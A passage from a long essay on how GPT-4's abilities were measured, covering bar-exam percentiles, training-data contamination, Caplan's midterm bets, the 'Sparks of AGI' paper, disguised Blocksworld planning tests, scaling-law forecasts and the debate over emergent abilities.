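GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with a lawyer. The comparison with first-time candidates is better supported. Someone who scores exactly 270 ranks at the bottom of those who passed, yet qualifies to practise. Candidates also gain little from beating the pass mark, so rank among those who passed is a poor measure of skill as a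 lawyer.

Martínez also checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice half 50 times. He got an average accuracy of 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. With a bare request to answer the question, accuracy fell to 70.9%, or about 150 points. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it rose to 79.5%, or about 164 points.

He had less confidence in the essay score. The graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in marking bar exams and no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first the graders knew which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who later marked some of them blind gave equal or higher scores. If the essay score were nine points lower, it would be at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. GPT-4 would still have passed, because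 its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated score can reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI checked for contamination by removing spaces and symbols from the questions and picking three random 50-character strings from each. If any string appeared in the training data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the exam score without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

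The check found no contamination in the bar exam or the Codeforces problems, but it flagged 39% of the LSAT questions and 73% of the AP US History questions. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it got 76% of the flagged questions right and 60% of the others. Across all the exams, including the flagged questions raised GPT-4's score about as often as it lowered it, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

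That conclusion is reliable only if the check found most of the contaminated questions. If it missed many, GPT-4 had also seen some of the "clean" questions, and comparing the two groups reveals little. OpenAI acknowledged that the check could miss a match because of a small difference in wording. It also did not check the data it used for RLHF, although that set was far smaller than the pre-training data.

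The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method superficial. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they pointed out that it would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers. They suggested instead using embedding distances, which measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

Their best evidence came from Codeforces problems, which have publication dates. Nearly all of GPT-4's training data came from before September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard for GPT-4, a split that extreme in favour of the older problems would happen by chance about once in 185,000 times. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on easy problems from 2021. It regularly solved those published before 5 September but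 none published after 12 September. It could also produce a link to a problem's contest from the title alone, without internet access.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised at least parts of old solutions. It also means that success on older programming problems was a poor guide to success on new ones. The poor Codeforces rating in OpenAI's report is unaffected, because OpenAI had used recent contests. Nobody could run the same experiment on most of the other exams, because their questions cannot be cleanly separated by date.

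Narayanan and Kapoor treated the bar exam as a probable exception because they inferred that OpenAI's collaborators had created a fresh test. But Martínez describes the multiple-choice questions as official ones that the examiners had already released and that researchers could buy from an authorised seller. Contamination was therefore still possible, though the paywall made it less likely.

### Whether a professional exam can test a machine

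Narayanan and Kapoor thought contamination was the smaller problem. Even if GPT-4 had never seen a particular question, it had seen so many similar ones in training that it could answer with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. A law student who passes the bar exam has probably developed skills that also help with a new statute or an unusual client. A model may pass without those skills, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has them. They cited the linguist Emily Bender, who said that human tests lack construct validity for machines, meaning the tests do not measure what they are supposed to measure.

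Their other objection was that professional exams, even for people, overemphasize knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and underemphasize practical skill. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work, so practising on old exams could raise a model's score without making it much more useful. Martínez added that people take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of text.

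The objection also came from within Stanford's CodeX, whose members had helped to run the bar exam test. In *Overcoming Turing*, Ma and Mandal (2023) of CodeX wrote that the "Big So What" of such results remained unanswered. Sixteen months later, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) made a similar complaint about MMLU, noting that few people use language models to answer complex scientific questions. He also cited a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others, which found that the abilities with the most impact are the hardest to measure.

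These arguments weaken the case that exam scores show professional skill, but they do less to explain why GPT-4 scored so much higher than GPT-3.5. Both models had trained on vast amounts of text, and both took the exams without the books and pressures that affect people. If GPT-4 scored higher because it was better at memorising, its advantage should shrink on unfamiliar questions. The best replies to the critics therefore came from people who tested the models on such questions.

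### Caplan's midterms

Caplan, the economist whose change of mind Aaronson had cited, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise too much and deliver too little. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

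GPT-4 took the labour economics exam about three months later and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. That was an A, which required at least 60. ChatGPT's D meant a score of 34 or lower, so GPT-4 had gained at least 39 points. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded a separate attempt and also gave it an A, though it didn't clear the threshold by a huge margin.

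In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave GPT-4 full marks for two answers about what particular economists had written, but only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply-and-demand problem about how licensing car mechanics would affect their wages. Without the two questions about economists' views, GPT-4 would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, still above the threshold for an A.

Caplan first suspected contamination, because he had posted the exam on his blog. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data, though OpenAI reported that there was a small amount of recent data. He then tested GPT-4 on an exam from a completely new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. One question asked how large a population must be before the costs of fighting a pandemic exceed the benefits, and GPT-4 correctly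 calculated 80 million.

The second exam rules out the simplest form of contamination, but Caplan knew he was marking GPT-4's answers. Some readers also complained that his questions rewarded agreement with his political views, which a model could learn from his published writing. But he had money at stake, which gave him an incentive to mark harshly.

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result when he gave ChatGPT nine questions from his final exams for second-year students. It scored zero. He wrote in The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) that he had expected it to get at least a few things right. When a reader submitted the same questions to GPT-4, it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. On Caplan's midterm, however, GPT-4 had received full marks for explaining Landsburg's own view of immigration.

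In March 2023, Caplan put his chance of winning the bet at 10–15%, but he did not concede. By early 2025, his odds on a prediction market were 7%. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is still more than two years away.

### A physics test with altered questions

In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), Colin West, a physicist at the University of Colorado, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Force Concept Inventory. This set of 30 multiple-choice questions is meant to separate students who understand Newton's laws from those who have memorised formulas. GPT-3.5 got 15 right and GPT-4 got 28. Among students finishing an introductory course at a large university, those scores would be at the 39th percentile and above the 96th.

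The test was not new, but its answers were hard to find. West confirmed that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages often used for training, did not include the websites most likely to have the solutions. OpenAI also used licensed data, so he could not rule out contamination completely. He also had to replace the diagrams in 20 questions with descriptions, which makes the comparison with students less exact.

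One of these questions describes a ball swinging in a circle on a rope that breaks while the ball is moving north. GPT-3.5 gave the relevant principle, that the ball continues in a straight line along its direction of motion, but then predicted that the ball would curve to the west. GPT-4 predicted that it would keep going north in a straight line. West judged 26 of GPT-4's 30 explanations entirely correct at an expert's level, and 10 of GPT-3.5's exactly correct.

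He also changed irrelevant details, such as turning a boy who throws a steel ball into a girl who tosses a rock. GPT-4's answers hardly changed, whether he reworded the questions or ran them again. This is a small version of the test that could help settle the dispute between Marcus and Aaronson, and GPT-4 did well on it.

GPT-4 did worse when West stopped wording his questions like a physics textbook. He described racing toy vehicles off a table with his young son, and asked whether his big truck flew further than the boy's small car because it was bulkier. GPT-4 said that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. An expert would have suggested that the father had pushed his truck faster. West ran only three brief tests of this kind, and other researchers got better answers with different wording. Still, a client or patient is more likely to describe a problem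 the way West described the toys than in the style of an exam question.

### How much of the gain remains

On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5, or about 2.4 standard deviations by Martínez's estimate for first-time candidates. GPT-3.5 was 57 points below the usual pass mark and GPT-4 was 28 points above it. OpenAI reported a rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which Martínez corrected to a rise of 60 percentile points, from the 2nd to the 62nd. He still called the improvement impressive, arguably more so because his correction also lowered GPT-3.5's rank. The essay score is the least certain part. On multiple choice alone, where he reproduced GPT-4's result, the rise was from the 6th percentile to the 79th.

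GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was broad but not universal. The gain is hard to call a new kind of ability, because GPT-3.5 already got half of West's physics questions right and GPT-4 was much more reliable on the same material. Comparing two models from one company also cannot show whether the field as a whole had advanced faster than its trend.

The essays are the part of the bar exam most relevant to professional work, because they resemble a lawyer's daily tasks more closely than multiple-choice questions do. GPT-4 did worst on them, ranking at only the 15th percentile among people who had passed. Even a perfect essay score would not measure the ability to interview clients, check sources or take responsibility for the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted studies of professionals using the tools in their jobs, because no exam could replace such studies.

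Caplan made a similar distinction in his betting. He had been badly wrong about how soon an AI would get an A, but he later bet Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, that the technology would not transform the economy. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044.

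## The "Sparks of AGI" paper

The fullest argument that GPT-4 had a new kind of ability came from Microsoft. Eight days after the model's release, fourteen researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper on an early version they had tested for months. They argued that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields without special prompting. They rated its performance as strikingly close to human level in all of these fields, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

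"Sparks of AGI" claimed less than its title suggests. It placed GPT-4 in a "new cohort" of models with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, so it mainly contrasted these models with older AI, not GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. It called GPT-4 a paradigm shift, but The Decoder quotes several of its reservations. The paper did not claim that GPT-4 came close to doing everything a person can do, or that it had goals of its own, and it described GPT-4's patterns of intelligence as "decidedly not human-like".

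"Sparks of AGI" takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement, signed by 52 psychologists, that describes a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The definition sets no minimum for any of these abilities, and GPT-4 was weak on some of them. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the same month as the paper, Bubeck called GPT-4 generally intelligent because it could discuss any topic, use tools and interact with people. He accepted the qualified label "lowercase" AGI because the model remembered nothing from one session to the next and nobody could easily teach it new concepts.

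### Why the team wrote its own tasks

Bubeck thought that standard benchmarks could no longer distinguish reasoning from memory, because GPT-4 might have been trained on any published test. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from Google. Its files contain an unusual code so that developers can find them and keep them out of training data. GPT-4 could produce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had been trained on all of BIG-bench. This shows only that some text containing the code was in the training data, but that was reason enough to distrust the scores.

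Bubeck also thought that exams for people tested the wrong things. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website offering mock interviews for Amazon programming jobs. He considered it misleading to infer that Amazon could hire the model, because interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

The team therefore invented tasks, often by combining subjects that rarely appear together. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes several. The researchers asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for US president. GPT-4 had surely trained on the standard proof and on plenty of verse, but if nobody had combined them this way, it could not simply copy the answer. It had to keep each step of the proof valid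 while making the lines rhyme.

### A unicorn, nine eggs and a sum

A drawing changed Bubeck's own mind about GPT-4. His three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, so he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to draw diagrams in code. The result was crude, but it had a head, a horn, legs and a tail in the right places. Bubeck was fairly sure nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ online, and he said later experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had not copied one.

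The researchers then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn, which it did. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because the model had to connect the code with parts of an animal and work out where the missing part belonged.

Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested spacing the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top, to make a flat surface for the next layer. The answer surprised the team because the model had learned about objects only from descriptions.

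A model can't solve a new task by copying, but it may still solve it by recombining familiar pieces. GPT-4 had probably seen other animals drawn in code and many descriptions of unicorns. Its TikZ drawing of a unicorn could therefore be the kind of interpolation that Marcus thought neural networks were good at. Bubeck took the same drawing as evidence that GPT-4 had a concept of a unicorn, so the drawing could not settle their disagreement.

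"Sparks of AGI" also reported failures. Bubeck's favourite was a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to change one digit of a sum to get a different total. For example, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 equals 588, and the target might be 615. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7, and changing 27 to 28 adds 21, but changing 21 to 22 adds 27, which solves the puzzle. A person would try several changes before answering, whereas GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and said it would work.

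This failure follows from how GPT-4 wrote its answers. It produced one token at a time and could not go back, so it committed to a digit before testing any. The mistake then became part of the text it used to predict the next words, and GPT-4 went on to justify it. Bubeck called these very serious limitations. "Sparks of AGI" raised the possibility in its abstract that deeper forms of AGI would require a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction.

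Yet he also thought that next-word prediction might be enough to create intelligence during training. His evidence was an experiment with small networks. A network trained only on systems of equations with three variables failed when given four, while one trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could also solve systems with four or five. Bubeck thought varied data forces a network to find general principles that it can recombine. He suggested that GPT-4's data was so varied that the only way to make sense of it was to become intelligent, which he admitted was "kind of a crazy sentence". The experiment makes his hypothesis more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of what happened inside GPT-4.

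### What outsiders could not check

Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint, which Communications of the ACM also published, was that scientists could not test the central claim without access to the training data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to that data, so a new task might no longer be a fair test once somebody had tried it. Undisclosed data is a smaller problem for an unusual task, such as writing a Gandhi letter about an electron, than for an exam question, but the researchers still had to guess what GPT-4 had never seen.

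Outsiders could not use the same model either. The Microsoft team tested a version that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If the public GPT-4 failed at one of the tasks, the authors could blame the difference between versions.

The examples also show that GPT-4 sometimes succeeded at tasks like the unicorn, but not how often. The researchers tried whatever occurred to them over several months and judged many of the answers by eye. Bubeck said that the model could do many, if not most, of the things he had expected to be beyond it. He told the podcast that he could not distinguish its understanding of other people's thoughts from an adult's, citing the thoughtful advice it gave after an argument with his wife. His co-author Ece Kamar acknowledged that the impressive behaviour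 was "not always consistent".

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" describes its own approach as subjective and informal. He accused big companies of turning research papers into PR pitches. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research, said they had chosen the phrase "Sparks of AGI" to capture other researchers' imagination. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which is a good reason to want independent tests. It is a weaker reason to reject the whole paper, because the paper openly reports failures that hurt its case.

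A separate problem was that the term AGI has no agreed meaning. Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot Eliza could also count as an early yet incomplete version of it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define AGI by benchmarks and others by a system's inner workings, its economic impact or "vibes". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the "sparks" claim as an example of an announcement that is hard to interpret for this reason.

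Attempts to define AGI have not settled the argument. *A Definition of AGI* proposed a measurable standard based on human cognition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* instead treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, which no single score can capture. On that view, neither a silly mistake nor an excellent result on one type of task settles whether a system has general intelligence. Marcus would therefore have read too much into GPT-4's failed sum, and Bubeck too much into its unicorn drawing.

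### Stacking blocks under false names

Two months after the "Sparks" paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported a controlled test of GPT-4's planning, which is part of the psychologists' definition. The test used 600 problems from Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in AI research. Each problem starts with three to five coloured blocks on a table or on top of each other, and the goal is to stack some of them in a given order. The solver may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

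The prompt explained the rules in English. GPT-4 wrote a complete plan, and a program called VAL ran the plan step by step to check whether every move was legal and the plan met the goal. This test avoided the two weaknesses of the unicorn test, because the researchers set the problems in advance and nobody had to judge the answers by eye.

GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems (35%), compared with eight for GPT-3.5. One worked example raised GPT-3.5's score to 37 but left GPT-4's almost unchanged, at 206. The researchers also gave one problem each to 50 people, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan.

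Next, the team disguised the problems by changing the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty became "harmony". The prompt still defined every action, so the problems were logically identical, and the change would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved only one, down from 210. With a worked example it solved 26, and with an example that also tracked the position of the blocks after each move it solved 54, or 9%. When the researchers used random strings instead of misleading words, it solved none without an example and 12 with an example.

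Valmeekam and his co-authors concluded that GPT-4's successes came from pattern matching and not from reasoning, because changing the names should not affect reasoning. Their comparison with people is limited because the volunteers saw only the ordinary problems, and some might also have struggled to "feast" one object from another. But confusing words alone are a poor explanation for GPT-4's sharp drop in performance, because it still solved only 10% of the problems in a later test where the researchers told it how to translate the disguised terms back into ordinary ones.

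By contrast, GPT-4's answers hardly changed when West reworded physics questions. The results differed because West's new words were as familiar as the old ones and kept their usual meanings. GPT-4 could apply what it had learned to sentences it had never seen, but it did badly when it had to rely on stated rules alone. Its abilities therefore went beyond memorisation but fell short of the "deep and flexible understanding" that the Microsoft team described.

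Feedback helped GPT-4 much more on ordinary problems than on disguised ones. The researchers took 50 ordinary problems it had got wrong, used VAL to identify the errors, and let it try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. On 50 disguised problems, it solved only five. Bubeck was right that GPT-4's inability to revise explained much of its trouble with planning, but not all of it.

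### How later models did on the blocks

For the next sixteen months, new models improved on the ordinary problems but hardly at all on the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that none of the standard language models reached 5% on the disguised set. That changed in September 2024 with o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

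| Solver | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 with one worked example | 34% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (best standard model on ordinary blocks in 2024) | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 97% |
| People | 78% | – |

o1-preview also solved 37% of the problems with new random names, so its result did not come only from recognising a published disguise. It was still unreliable on longer problems, solving 24% of 110 ordinary ones that had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves.

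The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). La Malfa and colleagues used the disguised blocks from the same benchmark, but they used only 50 problems in each of three runs and had an AI model grade the answers against a reference solution, which makes both scores less exact than VAL's. GPT-5.4's low score may also reflect its settings, since users can choose how much it reasons before answering. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into a formal language for a conventional planning program, the combined system solved all of them, so the model could describe the problems correctly even when it failed to solve them alone.

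Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder and more careful test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without the extra reasoning stage, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 solved 205 and 152 respectively, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with either kind of name and used far less computing power.

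Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised blocks as Blocksworld, so its training may have helped. But it never recognised four types of problem, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the model could work from the rules themselves.

Some models still have this weakness. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several medium-sized open models did very badly on disguised blocks problems. QwQ-32B did well, but it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning before solving one of these problems, far more than it needed for the ordinary version. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that renaming every term cut one model's success rate on blocks problems from 67.5% to 40%.

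The strongest models now plan reliably in some settings without outside help. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models to write out a full solution to a sliding-tile puzzle in one response, with no tools and no feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each completed all 960 attempts, on puzzles needing 10 to 40 moves. They were worse at finding the shortest solution, which Astra did 27% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 10%.

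### "Both parrot and spark"

Bubeck later moved to OpenAI and kept defending his way of judging intelligence. In March 2025 he debated Emily Bender, the linguist who had doubted that human exams could test machines and had helped coin "stochastic parrot" as a term for language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said it was an extraordinary claim that these models understand, and that it needed extraordinary evidence, including access to the data. Bubeck replied that understanding was "in the eye of the beholder". He said benchmarks could not reveal it and people had to probe a system for themselves. He described language models as both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting.

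This reply makes his position almost impossible to refute, since two people can probe the same model and form opposite impressions. In 2023 he had offered a stricter test: the discovery of new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human could prove. He called this the clearest line GPT-4 had not crossed, and imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The paper's claim about breadth has held up best. GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar combinations of subjects across many fields, and Caplan's new exam and West's altered physics questions support this without relying on Microsoft's judgment. The claim that its performance was close to human level in every area was too strong, since it solved 35% of the block problems while most of the volunteers solved theirs. Whether GPT-4 was an early AGI depends on the definition, which no experiment can settle.

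The evidence that GPT-4 had a new kind of ability is weaker still. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 at ordinary planning, but GPT-3.5 could already solve a few of the same problems. The large jump on the disguised blocks problems, where a model had to reason from rules without familiar words as cues, came eighteen months later with o1-preview. Marcus was right that GPT-4 had not solved planning, and Bubeck's team was right to suspect that the next advance would need more than next-word prediction. The models that made that advance still write one token at a time, but their developers also trained them to reason before they answer.

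## Predictable training and sudden new abilities

Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers accurately forecast the loss it would reach at the end. OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict. This predictability makes GPT-4 seem incremental, but in the same period other researchers were listing dozens of abilities that seemed to appear without warning as models grew.

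### The loss forecast

OpenAI could not afford to train a model of GPT-4's size several times with different settings. It tested its methods on small models instead, and used a scaling law to predict what the same methods would achieve with far more computing power. The law had this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the computing power used in training. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computing power a developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the size of the reducible loss, and b, a negative number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as computing power grows. OpenAI measured C in units of GPT-4's training run, so C was 1 for GPT-4 and the forecast was a + c. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run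 itself.

Under such a law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of the reducible loss. OpenAI did not publish its value of b, but if it were −0.05, ten times the computing power would leave 89% of the reducible loss, and 10,000 times would leave 63%.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. Memorising the test text therefore could not explain a good match between the forecast and the result. But OpenAI announced both at the same time, so outsiders had to take its word that it made the forecast first.

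A formula with only one variable works because developers can choose the best model size and amount of data for each budget. Scaling laws often treat the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are positive constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If N and D are chosen to minimize loss for a given amount of compute, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β).

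Finding the right constants is difficult. A 2020 analysis concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers followed it. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 had trained on too little text for its size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced much of the difficulty to how researchers tune small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to fit one accurately. They also warned that small errors compound when researchers extend a curve to much larger models. OpenAI's forecast was therefore an engineering achievement, even though it made GPT-4 look less surprising.

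### The coding forecast

Users care about what a model can do, and loss does not tell them that directly. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions. The pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this law to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

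C is again computing power, α and k are positive constants unrelated to those above, and the average covers a chosen set of problems. The logarithm makes slow early progress visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They registered their predictions before training finished. The published chart shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

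The method only worked for problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because without a success there was no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI suspected that the same law held for the harder problems but could not test this. The forecast therefore left out the problems on which a new ability would have been most obvious.

### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 entries and 11 winners. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The bet was still a bad decision, because it loses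 $46.70 on average.

The prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can wrongly learn that a bet was right if it won. Small models guessed. Larger ones fell below chance once their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, probably because they were now able to pick up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well.

Google's PaLM had shown the same reversal before GPT-4, as Wei, Kim and colleagues reported in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). They also tried adding one example to the prompt with its reasoning written out. Guessing would score 50%.

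| PaLM parameters | Original prompt | With one example of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 97.1% |

With the original prompt, the ability seems to appear suddenly between 62 and 540 billion parameters, but the 62-billion model already has it when given the extra example. Wei, Kim and their co-authors suggested that medium-sized models solve an easier "distractor task", here judging a bet by its result, while large models can ignore it and solve the intended task. They called this explanation speculative.

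Into the Unknown, a less famous task from the contest, is better evidence in GPT-4's favor. The model reads a short story and chooses which of two new facts would help to explain it. GPT-4 did well, while every other model that McKenzie and colleagues report on ended up below chance, including the largest PaLM at 36.7%. But the largest PaLM reached 83.4% when the prompt included an example of written reasoning, so an earlier model could also do the task with better prompting.

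Scale has not removed the problem everywhere. *On the Limits of Scale*, an October 2026 study of open models that process images and text, examined 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger one still did clearly worse in about a quarter of the cases.

### Abilities that appear with size

Hindsight neglect is part of a wider dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs steeply, so extending the flat part could not have predicted the climb.

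"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the network's design or its training task caused the failure. More scale turned out to be enough, because PaLM later beat guessing with the same basic design and about five times as much computing power as Chinchilla.

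However, the critical size varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better training data may have been one reason.

### Twenty steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement on the parts of an answer can look like a sudden new ability.

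Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of a completely correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A rise from 16 to 19.8 correct steps looks modest, but someone who counts correct answers from the same models sees an improvement from almost useless to fairly reliable.

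Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged. If a model got 80% of steps right and its mistakes all fell in the same answers, 80% of its answers would also be fully correct, and there would be no dramatic climb. On real tasks, errors are usually neither fully independent nor fully concentrated in the same answers.

The researchers tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was sometimes right. A short test can miss such rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

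They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probability the model gave to the right option. Finally, the team made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities simply by choosing a stricter score.

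These experiments are strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, and that it did in several well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that large language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages.

The same arithmetic could explain part of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on the ordinary block-stacking problems, from 1% to 35%, because a single illegal move made a whole plan fail. If a plan has ten moves and errors are independent, raising the reliability of each move from 65% to 90% would produce that gain. Nobody measured the reliability of single moves, so this is only a possible explanation.

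### Why users may still see a jump

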